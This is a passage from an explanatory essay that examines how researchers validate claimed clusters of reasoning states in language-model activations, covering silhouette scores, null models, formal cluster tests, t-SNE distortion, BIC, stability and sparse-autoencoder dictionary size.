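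$$a(x) = x^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)^2, \qquad b(x) = \tfrac{3}{4} - x ,$$

and the score is therefore

$$s(x) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - 2x^2}{\tfrac{3}{4} - x} .$$

This is 0 at the cut, rises to about 0.76 near $x = 0.19$ and falls slightly to 0.67 at the end of the line. The right half is a mirror image, so the average over all points is

$$\bar{s} = 2\int_0^{1/2} \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - 2x^2}{\tfrac{3}{4} - x}\, dx = 2 - 1.25 \ln 3 \approx 0.63 .$$

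By the rule of thumb, this is a reasonable clustering. Cutting the line into five equal pieces gives an average of about 0.56, and the average stays above 0.51 however many equal pieces the analyst makes.

The other two indices do no better. For the two halves, the Calinski-Harabasz index equals three times the number of points minus six, so it rises from 2,994 for a thousand points to 29,994 for ten thousand, even though the shape of the data stays the same. The Davies-Bouldin index is 0.5, fairly close to its ideal value of 0.

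Rousseeuw designed the silhouette as a plot of every point's score, which would show a difference here that is lost in the average. The scores on the line fall gradually to zero as points approach the cut. If there were a wide gap at 0.5, no point would score close to zero.

### Why the null model matters

How surprising a score of 0.63 is for the evenly spread points depends on which null model it is compared with.

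One option is to keep the points where they are and shuffle their cluster labels, so the clusters have the same sizes but random members. Each random cluster is scattered along the whole line, so $a$ and $b$ are almost equal and the score is about zero. The real partition scores much higher, but this only shows that k-means put nearby points together, which it does with any data.

Another option is to shuffle each feature separately, which keeps its values but breaks its relationships with the other features. The line has only one feature, so shuffling returns the same points and the same score of 0.63, and the test correctly gives no evidence of clusters.

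With more features, a continuum can score higher than this null too. Suppose the points lie evenly along the diagonal of a square, so that their two coordinates rise together. Cutting the diagonal in half still gives a score of 0.63. Shuffling the coordinates separately spreads the points over the whole square, and cutting the square in half gives less than 0.4. The analyst would have evidence that the two features are related, but not that there are two groups.

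A third null model draws points from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same average and covariance as the data. Covariance describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In one dimension, a Gaussian cut at its centre scores about 0.55. With enough points, the evenly spread data also score higher than this, because their distribution is flatter than a bell curve and has fewer points near the cut.

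| Null model | What it preserves | Score under the null | Would 0.63 look like evidence of clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels of the same cluster sizes | The points themselves | About 0 | Yes |
| Each feature shuffled separately | The values of each feature | 0.63 | No |
| One Gaussian with the same covariance | The spread and the linear relationships between features | About 0.55 | Yes, with enough points |
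| Even spread over the same range | The range of each feature | About 0.63 | No |

Every row uses the same data and the same partition, and the data have no gap, so both "yes" answers would be wrong. Random labels are the weakest of these null models because any continuum that k-means cuts into compact pieces will score higher than they do.

### Three formal tests

**The gap statistic.** Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) proposed this method in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*. It uses $W_k$, a measure of how spread out the points are within their clusters when there are $k$ of them. $W_k$ falls as $k$ rises in any data, so the method asks whether it falls faster than it would without clusters. The analyst:

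1. clusters the data with $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and records $\log W_k$ each time
2. generates a number of reference data sets that have no clusters, and clusters each of them in the same way
3. calculates the gap for each $k$, which is the average of $\log W_k$ in the reference data minus $\log W_k$ in the real data
4. chooses the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the next one, after allowing for simulation error.

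Unlike the silhouette, which needs at least two clusters, the gap statistic can return just one. This is useful because many procedures tend to report more than one cluster even when the data have no structure (Pérez-Reche, 2026, *The elbow statistic*). On the evenly spread line, the reference data look like the real data, so the gap stays near zero and the method should return one cluster.

The reference data are usually drawn evenly over the range of each feature, or over a box aligned with the directions in which the data vary most. In high dimensions, this choice can change the answer. *A Graph-based Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in High-dimensional Settings* (2024) reports simulations in which the first reference was of limited use when clusters differed in more than their averages. The second did poorly when the dimensions were correlated, and tended to give too few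 clusters. The silhouette also did poorly in these simulations.

The rule for choosing the number of clusters from the gaps also matters. *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) compares taking the largest gap with a more cautious rule, a version of the one in step 4. In 100 simulations with Gaussian clusters in 200 dimensions, taking the largest gap gave the true number of clusters 41 times and too many 59 times. The more cautious rule gave the true number 70 times, though it sometimes gave too few. Activations usually have many more than 200 dimensions before researchers compress them.

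**SigClust** tests whether a split into two clusters is stronger than a single Gaussian would produce. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2008 for data with many dimensions and few observations, such as measurements of gene activity. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) revised it in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*.

The analyst splits the data into two clusters with k-means and calculates the cluster index, which is the variation within the clusters divided by the total variation. A lower index means a stronger split. The analyst then estimates how much the data vary in each of their main directions, simulates many data sets from a Gaussian with the same variation, and splits each of these in two. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets with an index at least as low as the real one.

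Huang and colleagues derived the index that a single Gaussian gives when the split is as good as possible:

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_{i} \lambda_i} ,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the variance in the direction of greatest variation and the sum is the total variance. If one direction accounts for almost everything, the index approaches 0.36, which means that cutting a single bell curve in half removes nearly two thirds of the variation. The evenly spread line has an index of 0.25. SigClust would therefore reject the single Gaussian, given enough points, and an analyst could easily misread this as evidence of two groups.

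SigClust defines a cluster as data from one Gaussian, so Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread data may not count as a single cluster. They argue that the definition makes a very hard problem tractable and has given sensible results in bioinformatics. It is less suitable where there is no reason to expect Gaussian data. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) makes this objection and proposes comparing the data with any distribution that has a single peak.

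The formula also depends on variances that are hard to estimate in high dimensions from few observations. Huang and colleagues found that the original version of SigClust produced far too many false positives when one direction had much greater variance than the rest. Their new estimate fixed this case but produced false positives when the large variances were modest, so they recommend combining the two. Tests on activations dominated by one direction would need the same precaution.

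SigClust can also miss small groups. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) gives an example where the standard test fails to confirm a split between outliers and the other points. The test could likewise miss a rare reasoning state, such as backtracking in a model that seldom backtracks.

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) presents a test of whether a single variable has more than one peak. For each value, the analyst plots the share of the data at or below it. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the closest curve with that shape, and the dip is the largest vertical distance between that curve and the data's curve. A large dip is evidence of at least two peaks.

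The test judges whether the dip is large by comparing it with the dips of samples from an even spread. Hartigan and Hartigan chose this reference because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks. The test therefore handles the evenly spread line correctly. Of the three, it comes closest to testing whether there is a gap, or at least a thinner region, between two groups.

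The dip test's main limitation is that it works on one variable at a time, while an activation may have thousands. The analyst therefore has to choose a direction and measure each point's position along it. Choosing the direction in which the clusters look most distinct can create the result. When there are more dimensions than points, any two groups, even randomly chosen ones, normally have a direction along which each group falls on its own single value. The dip test would then find two peaks every time. Choosing the direction on half of the data and testing it on the other half avoids this problem.

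The dip test can also miss real categories. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions and the same spread form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Finding a single peak is therefore evidence against clear separation, but it doesn't prove that there is only one category.

### What Goudarzi and colleagues found

Goudarzi and colleagues made one of the more extensive attempts to validate reasoning clusters. They asked whether models organise mathematical work by topic, such as geometry or algebra, or by approach, such as testing divisors or isolating a variable. They gave the same 3,800 problems from five sources to eight open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. This made 40 combinations of model and source, which they call cells.

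Each model first wrote its own solution. The researchers then ran the same text through the model again and recorded three numbers for each of its components. Two were measures of the average size of the activations during the reasoning. The third was activation size multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions were to that component. The researchers compressed these numbers to 20 dimensions and applied k-means separately in each cell, trying every K from 5 to 12 and keeping the K with the highest silhouette score.

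This produced 225 clusters across the 40 cells, with a mean silhouette score of 0.204. The researchers then ran separate tests of structure, meaning and the effect of changing the prompt.

| Source of problems | Mean K | Mean silhouette | Clusters judged coherent by Claude Opus 4.7 | Clusters judged coherent by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Mathematics (generated from templates) | 6.75 | 0.283 | 87.0% | 81.5% |
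| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5.38 | 0.166 | 90.7% | 88.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.00 | 0.175 | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| MathQA (word problems) | 5.25 | 0.200 | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| NuminaMath (competition problems) | 5.75 | 0.195 | 76.1% | 71.7% |

For each cell, Goudarzi and colleagues generated 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes and calculated their silhouette scores. The actual partition scored higher than all 200 in every cell, and the researchers conclude that the clusters are real.

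Scoring higher than random labels, the first null model in the earlier table, doesn't show that the states are real in the sense of being separate, because a continuum divided into clusters would also score higher. The mean silhouette of 0.204 is below the usual threshold for even weak structure. However, high scores are harder to reach in 20 dimensions than on a line, so the low score doesn't rule out separate groups.

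The researchers' comparison with text also shows that the test is easy to pass. When they clustered the solutions by their words instead of the activations, the clusters also beat random labels in all 40 cells. But the text clusters mostly followed topic. A single topic accounted for more than 70% of the solutions in 81.8% of the text clusters, compared with 36.9% of the activation clusters. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between two partitions and is about 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.38 between text clusters and topics and 0.10 between activation clusters and topics.

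Goudarzi and colleagues take this to mean that the text is organised by topic and the activations by approach. Both may be sound ways to classify the same solutions, as a pluralist would expect. But since two such different partitions both pass the test, passing it is no reason to prefer either one. The researchers also report the judges' ratings only for the activation clusters, so we don't know how many of the text clusters the judges would have found coherent by approach.

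The researchers also never tried fewer than five clusters, so they could not have found two, three or four, and the silhouette cannot test for one. In all eight MATH cells, the best K was 5, the lowest value allowed. The averages for the other sources imply that at least 21 of the 40 cells were at this limit. A lower K might have scored better in these cells, which would be easy to check by extending the search down to K = 2.

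**Meaning.** In the second test, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, judged whether the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster shared an approach. A cluster counted as coherent only if at least four of the five followed the approach and the label was more specific than a topic or cut across topics. For comparison, the models judged 80 sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters in the same cell. They found 82.2% and 77.3% of the real clusters coherent, but only 6.2% and 11.2% of the random sets.

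This is good evidence that solutions with similar activations tend to share an approach that a reader can name. One cluster included solutions to problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, which topic labels would have separated. All five solutions turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what remained. The result gives some support to the idea that the clusters are projectible, since the judges identified something that the clustering procedure had not used directly.

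A high cluster score is weak evidence that the groups are separate. The five solutions closest to a cluster's centre are also close to each other, while five random solutions usually are not. Dividing people into five bands by height would produce the same pattern, because the five people nearest the middle of a band are almost the same height. A fairer control would use five neighbouring solutions from the border between two clusters. If the judges found these just as coherent, that would suggest the borders do not mark real divisions.

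The table also suggests that coherence and separation are different things. GSM8K had the lowest mean silhouette of the five sources but the highest share of coherent clusters according to both judges.

In the third test, the researchers wrote two kinds of prompt variants for 50 problems. Some asked for the same solution in different words, and others asked the model to use a particular approach. If the clusters reflect approach, the second kind should move a solution to another cluster more often than the first.

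The requests for different approaches led to at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the reworded prompts stayed in the original cluster. In the eighth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, only 48% did, so its clusters seem to depend heavily on wording.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of problems whose variants did not all fall in the same cluster, and the second is the share of single prompts that stayed in their original cluster. If 72% of reworded prompts stay in their cluster, as in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and each one moves independently, about 40% of pairs will have one prompt that stays and one that moves. The corresponding figure for changes of approach in that model was 64%. The difference is still in the direction the researchers expected, but it is smaller than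 the published figures may suggest.

The prompting test suggests that the clusters carry information about a solution's approach. It doesn't show that approaches form discrete groups, because asking for a new approach could also move a solution across a boundary drawn through a continuum. Goudarzi and colleagues say that the clusters are not a unique taxonomy and that they have not identified the mechanisms behind them.

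A stronger test of separation would replace the random labels with simulated solutions drawn from a single Gaussian or another distribution without clusters. The simulated data would have to go through every step applied to the real data, including the rescaling and the choice of K, because each step can raise the score.

### Higher scores with weaker comparisons

Other studies report much higher silhouettes but have less to compare them with. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For programming problems, the silhouette rose from 0.13 in the smaller model to 0.42 in the larger, and Anderson describes the larger model's code reasoning as a "lattice" of discrete strategic modes.

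The clusters come from 164 problems, and the reported score is the highest of those obtained with several values of K. Anderson's methods include no null model, so we can't easily tell what score continuous data would have received. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The clusters may reflect strategies the model has already selected, but they may equally reflect similarities between the problems.

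Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) did use a comparison in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They tracked the activations of six models as the models wrote 100-token passages. They then clustered the activations from each run and chose the number of clusters, K, with BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The mean silhouette over 1,080 runs was 0.517, and the most common K was 4. They interpret the clusters as attractors, regions where the model's activity tends to settle.

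The researchers made their null model by shuffling the order of the activations in time. The silhouette depends only on the distances between points, which shuffling doesn't change. Yet they report that the real scores were significantly higher, and it isn't clear what could have caused the difference, unless something else in the procedure changed.

The same paper assumes that activations move along a smooth path as the model writes. Activations that moved steadily in a straight line would have no attractors, yet cutting their path into four equal pieces would give a silhouette score of about 0.57. Real paths are more complicated, but a silhouette score of 0.517 is not enough to tell an attractor from a piece of a steady path.

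### Plots that show gaps the data lack

Researchers often support a list of states with a picture, as Yu and colleagues did using t-SNE. This method and a similar one, UMAP, turn data with many dimensions into a flat plot while trying to keep neighbouring points together. The width of the empty space between clusters in the plot does not reliably show how far apart the groups are in the original data.

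In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that, for any data set with clusters, one can construct another with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero.

The reason lies in how t-SNE measures closeness. For points $i$ and $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$, it calculates

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)} ,$$

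where $\sigma_i$ adjusts for how crowded the area around point $i$ is. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so nothing changes. Suppose that points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 2, which gives a silhouette of 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes the distances about 31.64 and 31.69. The silhouette falls to about 0.0015, but the plot stays the same.

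This matters for activations because adding many dimensions of independent noise has almost the same effect, increasing all the squared distances by roughly the same amount. An analyst could not tell from the plot whether two islands were far apart in the activations or differed only slightly relative to a large amount of noise.

t-SNE plots still contain useful information. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the method recovers clusters that are well separated. The modified data sets of Bergam and colleagues also keep every point's neighbours in the same order, so an island in the plot can reflect a real, if small, difference. The mistake is to reason backwards, from a gap in the plot to a gap of similar size in the data.

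A cluster score can depend heavily on the space in which it is measured. Contreras (2026), in *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, described 619 khipus, the knotted cords that the Inka Empire used to keep records, with 27 features such as cord length, knot type and colour. UMAP followed by HDBSCAN gave three clusters. Their silhouette score was 0.82 in the flat UMAP plot but only 0.06 in the original 27 features.

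Contreras then built two null models and ran 1,000 simulated data sets from each through the same procedure. The score in the original features was significant against a single Gaussian (p = 0.036), but not against data made by shuffling each feature separately (p = 0.949). The shuffled data scored 0.259 on average, well above the real khipus. Many of the features were skewed or had many zeros. Contreras attributes the significant result to this skew and these zeros, which shuffling preserves but a Gaussian does not, rather than to types of khipu.

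Many of the zeros represented missing information. The clusters largely reflected whether cataloguers had recorded which way the cords were twisted. A simple rule based on gaps in the records predicted a khipu's cluster with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for always guessing the largest cluster. One subset of 467 khipus passed the shuffling test, but no longer did after Contreras removed 37 records from a single contributor's account. Contreras had interpreted the clusters as types of khipu in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew that interpretation.

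## Why do studies find different numbers of states, and does stability settle it?

Studies of reasoning states report different numbers partly because researchers use different rules to choose the number of clusters, K, and the rules measure different things. Some researchers defend their choice by showing that they get the same groups when they repeat the analysis. This is worth checking, but repeated analyses can divide a continuum into the same arbitrary groups just as reliably.

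### Elbow, silhouette and BIC

The elbow method chooses the number of clusters, K, using the clustering error, which is the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. With the best possible centres, this error falls as K rises in any data. The analyst plots the error against K and looks for a bend, after which adding clusters reduces it only a little.

A plot of leftover variation against the number of clusters can bend even when the data contains no groups. If points lie evenly along a line, cutting it into K equal pieces leaves 1/K² of the original variation. Two clusters leave 25%, three leave 11%, four leave 6% and five leave 4%. The curve flattens quickly after two or three clusters, and an analyst could easily mistake this for evidence of real groups.

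Venhoff and colleagues chose the size of their dictionaries by looking for an elbow in a different score. This score averaged a language model's judgments of how consistently it could sort sentences into the categories, how confident it was in the assignments and how different the categories were from each other. They tried sizes from 5 to 50 in steps of five. Scores rose with size, and the elbow came at 10 to 20 categories overall but earlier for some models, so the final dictionaries have 5 to 15. This method suits the aim of producing a readable list, but a good score, like agreement between human raters, doesn't mean that there are gaps between the categories.

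Other researchers pick the K with the highest silhouette score or the lowest BIC. BIC applies to models that assign a probability to the data, such as mixture models:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L} ,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of data points and $\hat{L}$ is the probability (strictly, the likelihood) of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A better fit lowers BIC and extra parameters raise it.

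In one dimension, a normal (bell-shaped) curve has two parameters, its average and its variance. A mixture of two normal curves has five, two for each curve and one for the share of the data that belongs to the first. The second curve therefore increases the penalty by $3 \ln n$ for $n$ data points, which is about 21 for a thousand points and 28 for ten thousand.

As the sample grows, the benefit of adding a component grows much faster than the penalty. Suppose the data come from one slightly skewed group, and a second component improves the average log-likelihood by 0.01 per point. The benefit is $2 \times 0.01 \times n$, or 20 for a thousand points and 200 for ten thousand. An analyst would choose one component with a thousand points and two with ten thousand. The group is the same in both cases, but the larger sample makes it clearer that its shape isn't normal.

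BIC is therefore a guide to how many curves are needed to describe a density. That number equals the number of groups only if each group has the shape the model assumes.

### One skewed group, several normal curves

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. They use growth mixture models to sort people into classes by how something such as reading ability or alcohol use changes over time. In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran warned in *Psychological Methods* that these models can find several classes in a single group whose scores are not normally distributed.

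Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, used Bauer and Curran's model to measure how often this happens. They simulated five measurements per person from a single group, with 500 samples for each combination of sample size and distribution shape, then fitted one-class and two-class models. The table shows how often BIC wrongly favoured two classes when the model assumed normal distributions.

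| People in each sample | Normal data | Slightly skewed data | More skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

With normal data, larger samples made BIC more accurate. With skewed data, errors became much more common as samples grew from 200 to 3,200.

BIC never favoured two classes when the researchers used the skew-t, a more flexible curve that allows for skew and heavy tails. However, they simulated only single groups, so the results do not show how often this curve would miss separate groups that do exist. BIC was also unreliable for choosing the curve's shape. In both skewed conditions with 3,200 people, the model with the lowest average BIC had two classes and heavy but symmetrical tails.

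Guerra-Peña and colleagues also analysed real reading scores from 3,856 American children, who took four assessments in kindergarten and first grade. The true number of classes in these data, if there is one, is unknown. BIC gave four classes with skew-t curves, five with normal curves and six with each of two other shapes.

The journal published replies to Bauer and Curran in 2003. Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly argued that there is no true model to discover, and that a false model can still summarise data and make useful predictions. Bengt Muthén recommended checking classes against evidence from outside the model, such as whether children with slow progress in mathematics later drop out of school. Both replies seem reasonable, but neither justifies using BIC to count groups. Cudeck and Henly defend what Hennig would call a constructive aim, and Muthén's check tests whether the classes are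 projectible.

A mixture model can also be a useful rough description of a continuum. Its classes then work like the bars of a histogram, where each bar's position shows a class's average and its height shows the class's share of the population. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) note that researchers often want to go further and interpret such classes as literal subpopulations.

The same caution applies to the four regimes that Carson and Reisizadeh found with a mixture model, and to the attractors that Zhang, Dong and Li counted using BIC. If the underlying groups are skewed or curved, some components may only be fitting that shape. Researchers could test this by refitting the data with more flexible curves and checking whether the number of components, K, falls. They could also add more traces of the same kind and check whether K keeps rising, as it would if the extra components described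 finer details of one irregular shape.

### A case where the method decides the count

Different methods can give very different results on the same data, as a dispute about metaphors shows. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 50 times for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the responses formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. These responses are finished outputs rather than reasoning steps, but counting clusters poses the same problem in both.

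Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained 2,150 responses to this prompt from Jiang and colleagues. These came from 43 models that the original team had studied, though not the same set of 25 that produced the two-cluster picture. An embedding model turned each response into a list of numbers, and Schaeffer and colleagues looked for clusters in three ways:

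- They fitted mixtures of rounded groups on a sphere and chose K by BIC.
- They used HDBSCAN, the density-based method.
- They linked each response to its 20 nearest neighbours and looked for a gap in the eigenvalues of the resulting network. This is a spectral method.

The table also includes smaller samples from the same responses, as well as 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 other models with a slightly reworded prompt.

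| Responses to the time prompt | Mixture model with BIC | HDBSCAN | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,150 from the original team | 42 or 44 | 5 | 4 |
| Samples of 750 from these, covering 15 models | 16 to 18 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 750 from 15 other models | 31 | 11 | 14 |

The mixture model gave 42 clusters when the embeddings had 128 dimensions and 44 when they had 256. The methods give different counts partly because they define a cluster differently. A mixture model may need several components to describe one irregular dense region that HDBSCAN would treat as a single cluster.

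Sample size also affects the number of states found. The mixture model's count fell from 42 to between 16 and 18 in the smaller samples. We would expect this from the BIC formula, although the smaller samples also covered fewer models and so probably had less variety. HDBSCAN is also sensitive to sample size, because Schaeffer and colleagues required at least 15 responses in a cluster. That is 0.7% of the full set but 2% of a sample of 750, so small clusters could more easily disappear in the smaller samples.

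HDBSCAN found exactly two clusters in the full set at coarser settings, such as a minimum cluster size of 50, and so did the spectral method with 50 neighbours. An analyst who expected two clusters could therefore have chosen settings that produced them. Schaeffer and colleagues consider these settings too coarse, and they emphasise that there are more than two clusters rather than any exact count. However, in the smaller samples, HDBSCAN and the spectral method sometimes found two clusters or fewer even at the standard settings, which qualifies that finding.

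Stronger evidence comes from reading the text. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record everything that each response compared time to, without using the embeddings. Of the original team's 2,150 responses, 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The responses contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 without one model that answered with long lists. This contradicts the description of two main clusters, but it doesn't support 42, 5 or 4 either. The responses have one very common metaphor and many rare ones, so a single number of clusters is a poor summary. A single number of states could also be a poor summary of a model that mostly makes ordinary deductions and occasionally does one of many other things.

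### How researchers measure stability

When several values of K are possible, researchers often prefer the one that gives the most stable partition. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines instability as the expected distance $d$ between the partitions that a method produces from two samples of the same size:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(K, n) = \mathbb{E}\left[ d\big(C_K(S_n),\, C_K(S'_n)\big) \right] .$$

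Here $S_n$ and $S'_n$ are separate samples of $n$ points, and $C_K$ is the partition into K clusters. A researcher with only one data set can approximate separate samples by taking random subsets of it or adding noise. Changing the data too much may destroy the structure she is looking for, but every partition will look stable if she changes it too little.

She also needs a way to compare partitions that ignores the cluster numbers, because one run's cluster 3 may be another run's cluster 1. The Rand index, $R$, takes every pair of points and asks whether the two partitions treat it alike, by putting both points in the same cluster or by putting them in different ones. $R$ is the share of pairs on which the partitions agree. The adjusted Rand index corrects for the agreement expected if the cluster sizes stayed the same but the members were random:

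$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]} .$$

For example, suppose one analyst divides six reasoning steps into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. They agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so $R$ is 0.67. Random partitions with these cluster sizes would agree on 0.51 of pairs on average, so the adjusted index is only 0.32. The analysts disagree only about where step 3 belongs, but one step out of six is a fairly large disagreement.

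### A stable cut with no gap

Suppose points are spread evenly, with no gaps, over a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide. K-means with K = 2 will cut the rectangle across the middle, because this makes the halves much more compact than a lengthwise cut would.

The cut moves slightly from sample to sample. With a thousand points, the standard deviation of its position is about 0.9% of the rectangle's length. Partitions from two samples will therefore differ on about 1% of the rectangle on average, and their adjusted Rand index will be about 0.96. With ten thousand points, the index will be about 0.99. A partition can therefore be highly reproducible even when the points don't form two separate groups.

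Now suppose the points fill a square. A vertical cut and a horizontal cut are equally good, so which one k-means makes depends on small differences between samples. About half of all pairs of samples will be cut in different directions, giving an adjusted index close to 0. Neither the square nor the rectangle contains groups, and the square's clusters are less stable only because its sides are equal.

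Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál proved a general version of this result in *A sober look at clustering stability* (2006). They considered an ideal form of k-means that always finds the partition with the lowest error. As the sample grows, the instability falls to zero if the underlying distribution has one best partition for a given K, but not if several are equally good. Real data are seldom perfectly symmetrical, so exact ties are rare. With enough data, this ideal method is therefore normally stable for every K, including wrong ones, an implication von Luxburg calls "distressing".

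The theorem also applies when the data contain real groups. Von Luxburg gives the example of three clusters, two of which are closer to each other than to the third. K-means with K = 2 reliably merges the close pair, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong.

Von Luxburg still defends a limited use of stability. Even if instability falls to zero for every K, it can fall faster for some values than for others. Moving a cut through an empty region reassigns almost no points, while moving one through a dense region reassigns many. High instability in ideal k-means therefore tends to mean that some cuts pass through dense regions. However, partitions can be stable even when their boundaries run through dense regions. Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed examples of this, though von Luxburg considers them artificial and expects them to be rare in practice.

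Ordinary k-means can also settle on a suboptimal partition, depending on where its centres start, and this makes stability more informative. In a 2009 result that von Luxburg describes, Bubeck and colleagues considered data from two well-separated normal distributions. If the starting centres cover both groups, k-means with K = 2 reliably finds them. With K = 3 it has to split one group, and it splits each about half the time. When groups are well separated, instability is therefore good evidence that K is too large. Stability is weaker evidence that K is right, because a K that is too small can also give stable results.

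A null model helps here too. Researchers can measure instability in simulated data without clusters and divide the real value by the simulated one. For the rectangle, evenly spread simulated points would be just as stable as the real ones, so the ratio would be close to 1, giving no evidence of groups. This correction also matters because instability tends to rise with K even in data without clusters. But in von Luxburg's experience it often made no difference, and at the time she knew of no convincing study comparing its different versions.

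A partition into reasoning states that changes whenever the researcher draws new traces can't support a claim that it is the only correct one. A stable partition passes this minimum test, but other partitions may pass it too. The long rectangle also gives stable partitions with three, four or five clusters, and stability alone doesn't show that any of them is the right one.

### Does a dictionary of features have a natural size?

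The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary raises much the same question as K, because one direction in a small dictionary can become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a direction for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split in a larger dictionary into three directions, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Before researchers noticed feature splitting, they hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features.

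Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the original hope that sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be divided further. They used eight dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 directions, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

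The test for completeness was to move directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some mostly duplicated what the smaller dictionary already had, but others improved its reconstruction of the activations, so it must have been missing information. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing close to it.

To test whether features could be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one of the larger dictionaries. It approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the original ones. They also resembled the directions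 in dictionaries that had about 2,304 directions to begin with.

Leask and colleagues think this happens because training rewards dictionaries that use few directions at a time. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six directions, one for each colour and shape, needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for every combination, so it needs only one, but "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square". They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. They do not rule out that canonical units exist, and they studied only two models.

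The random seed can also matter. According to Venhoff and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features matched between large dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that these differences are compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that a model's representation of a text $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

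$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $z_i(x)$ measures how strongly the text has that feature and is zero for most features. They call the features in this list atoms.

Peng and colleagues proved that if such a list exists and the texts are varied enough, no other list can describe the texts as efficiently. Any smaller list that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some texts. The theorem does not show that a real model has atoms, so Peng and colleagues derived testable predictions.

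The predictions rest on what they call the recovery principle. As a dictionary grows, it should recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. An atom that appears in a share $p_i$ of texts is certain to be recovered by a dictionary of size $m$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the sum adds up the shares of all atoms less common than the $m$-th. In other words, an atom has to be common compared with everything that the dictionary has no room for. The autoencoder also has to use a suitable number of directions for each text.

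Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

- **Many features in a small dictionary should appear in every larger one.** Of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% in the Gemini model and 69.4% in the Nemotron model had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries.
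- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, gave at most 15% and usually none.
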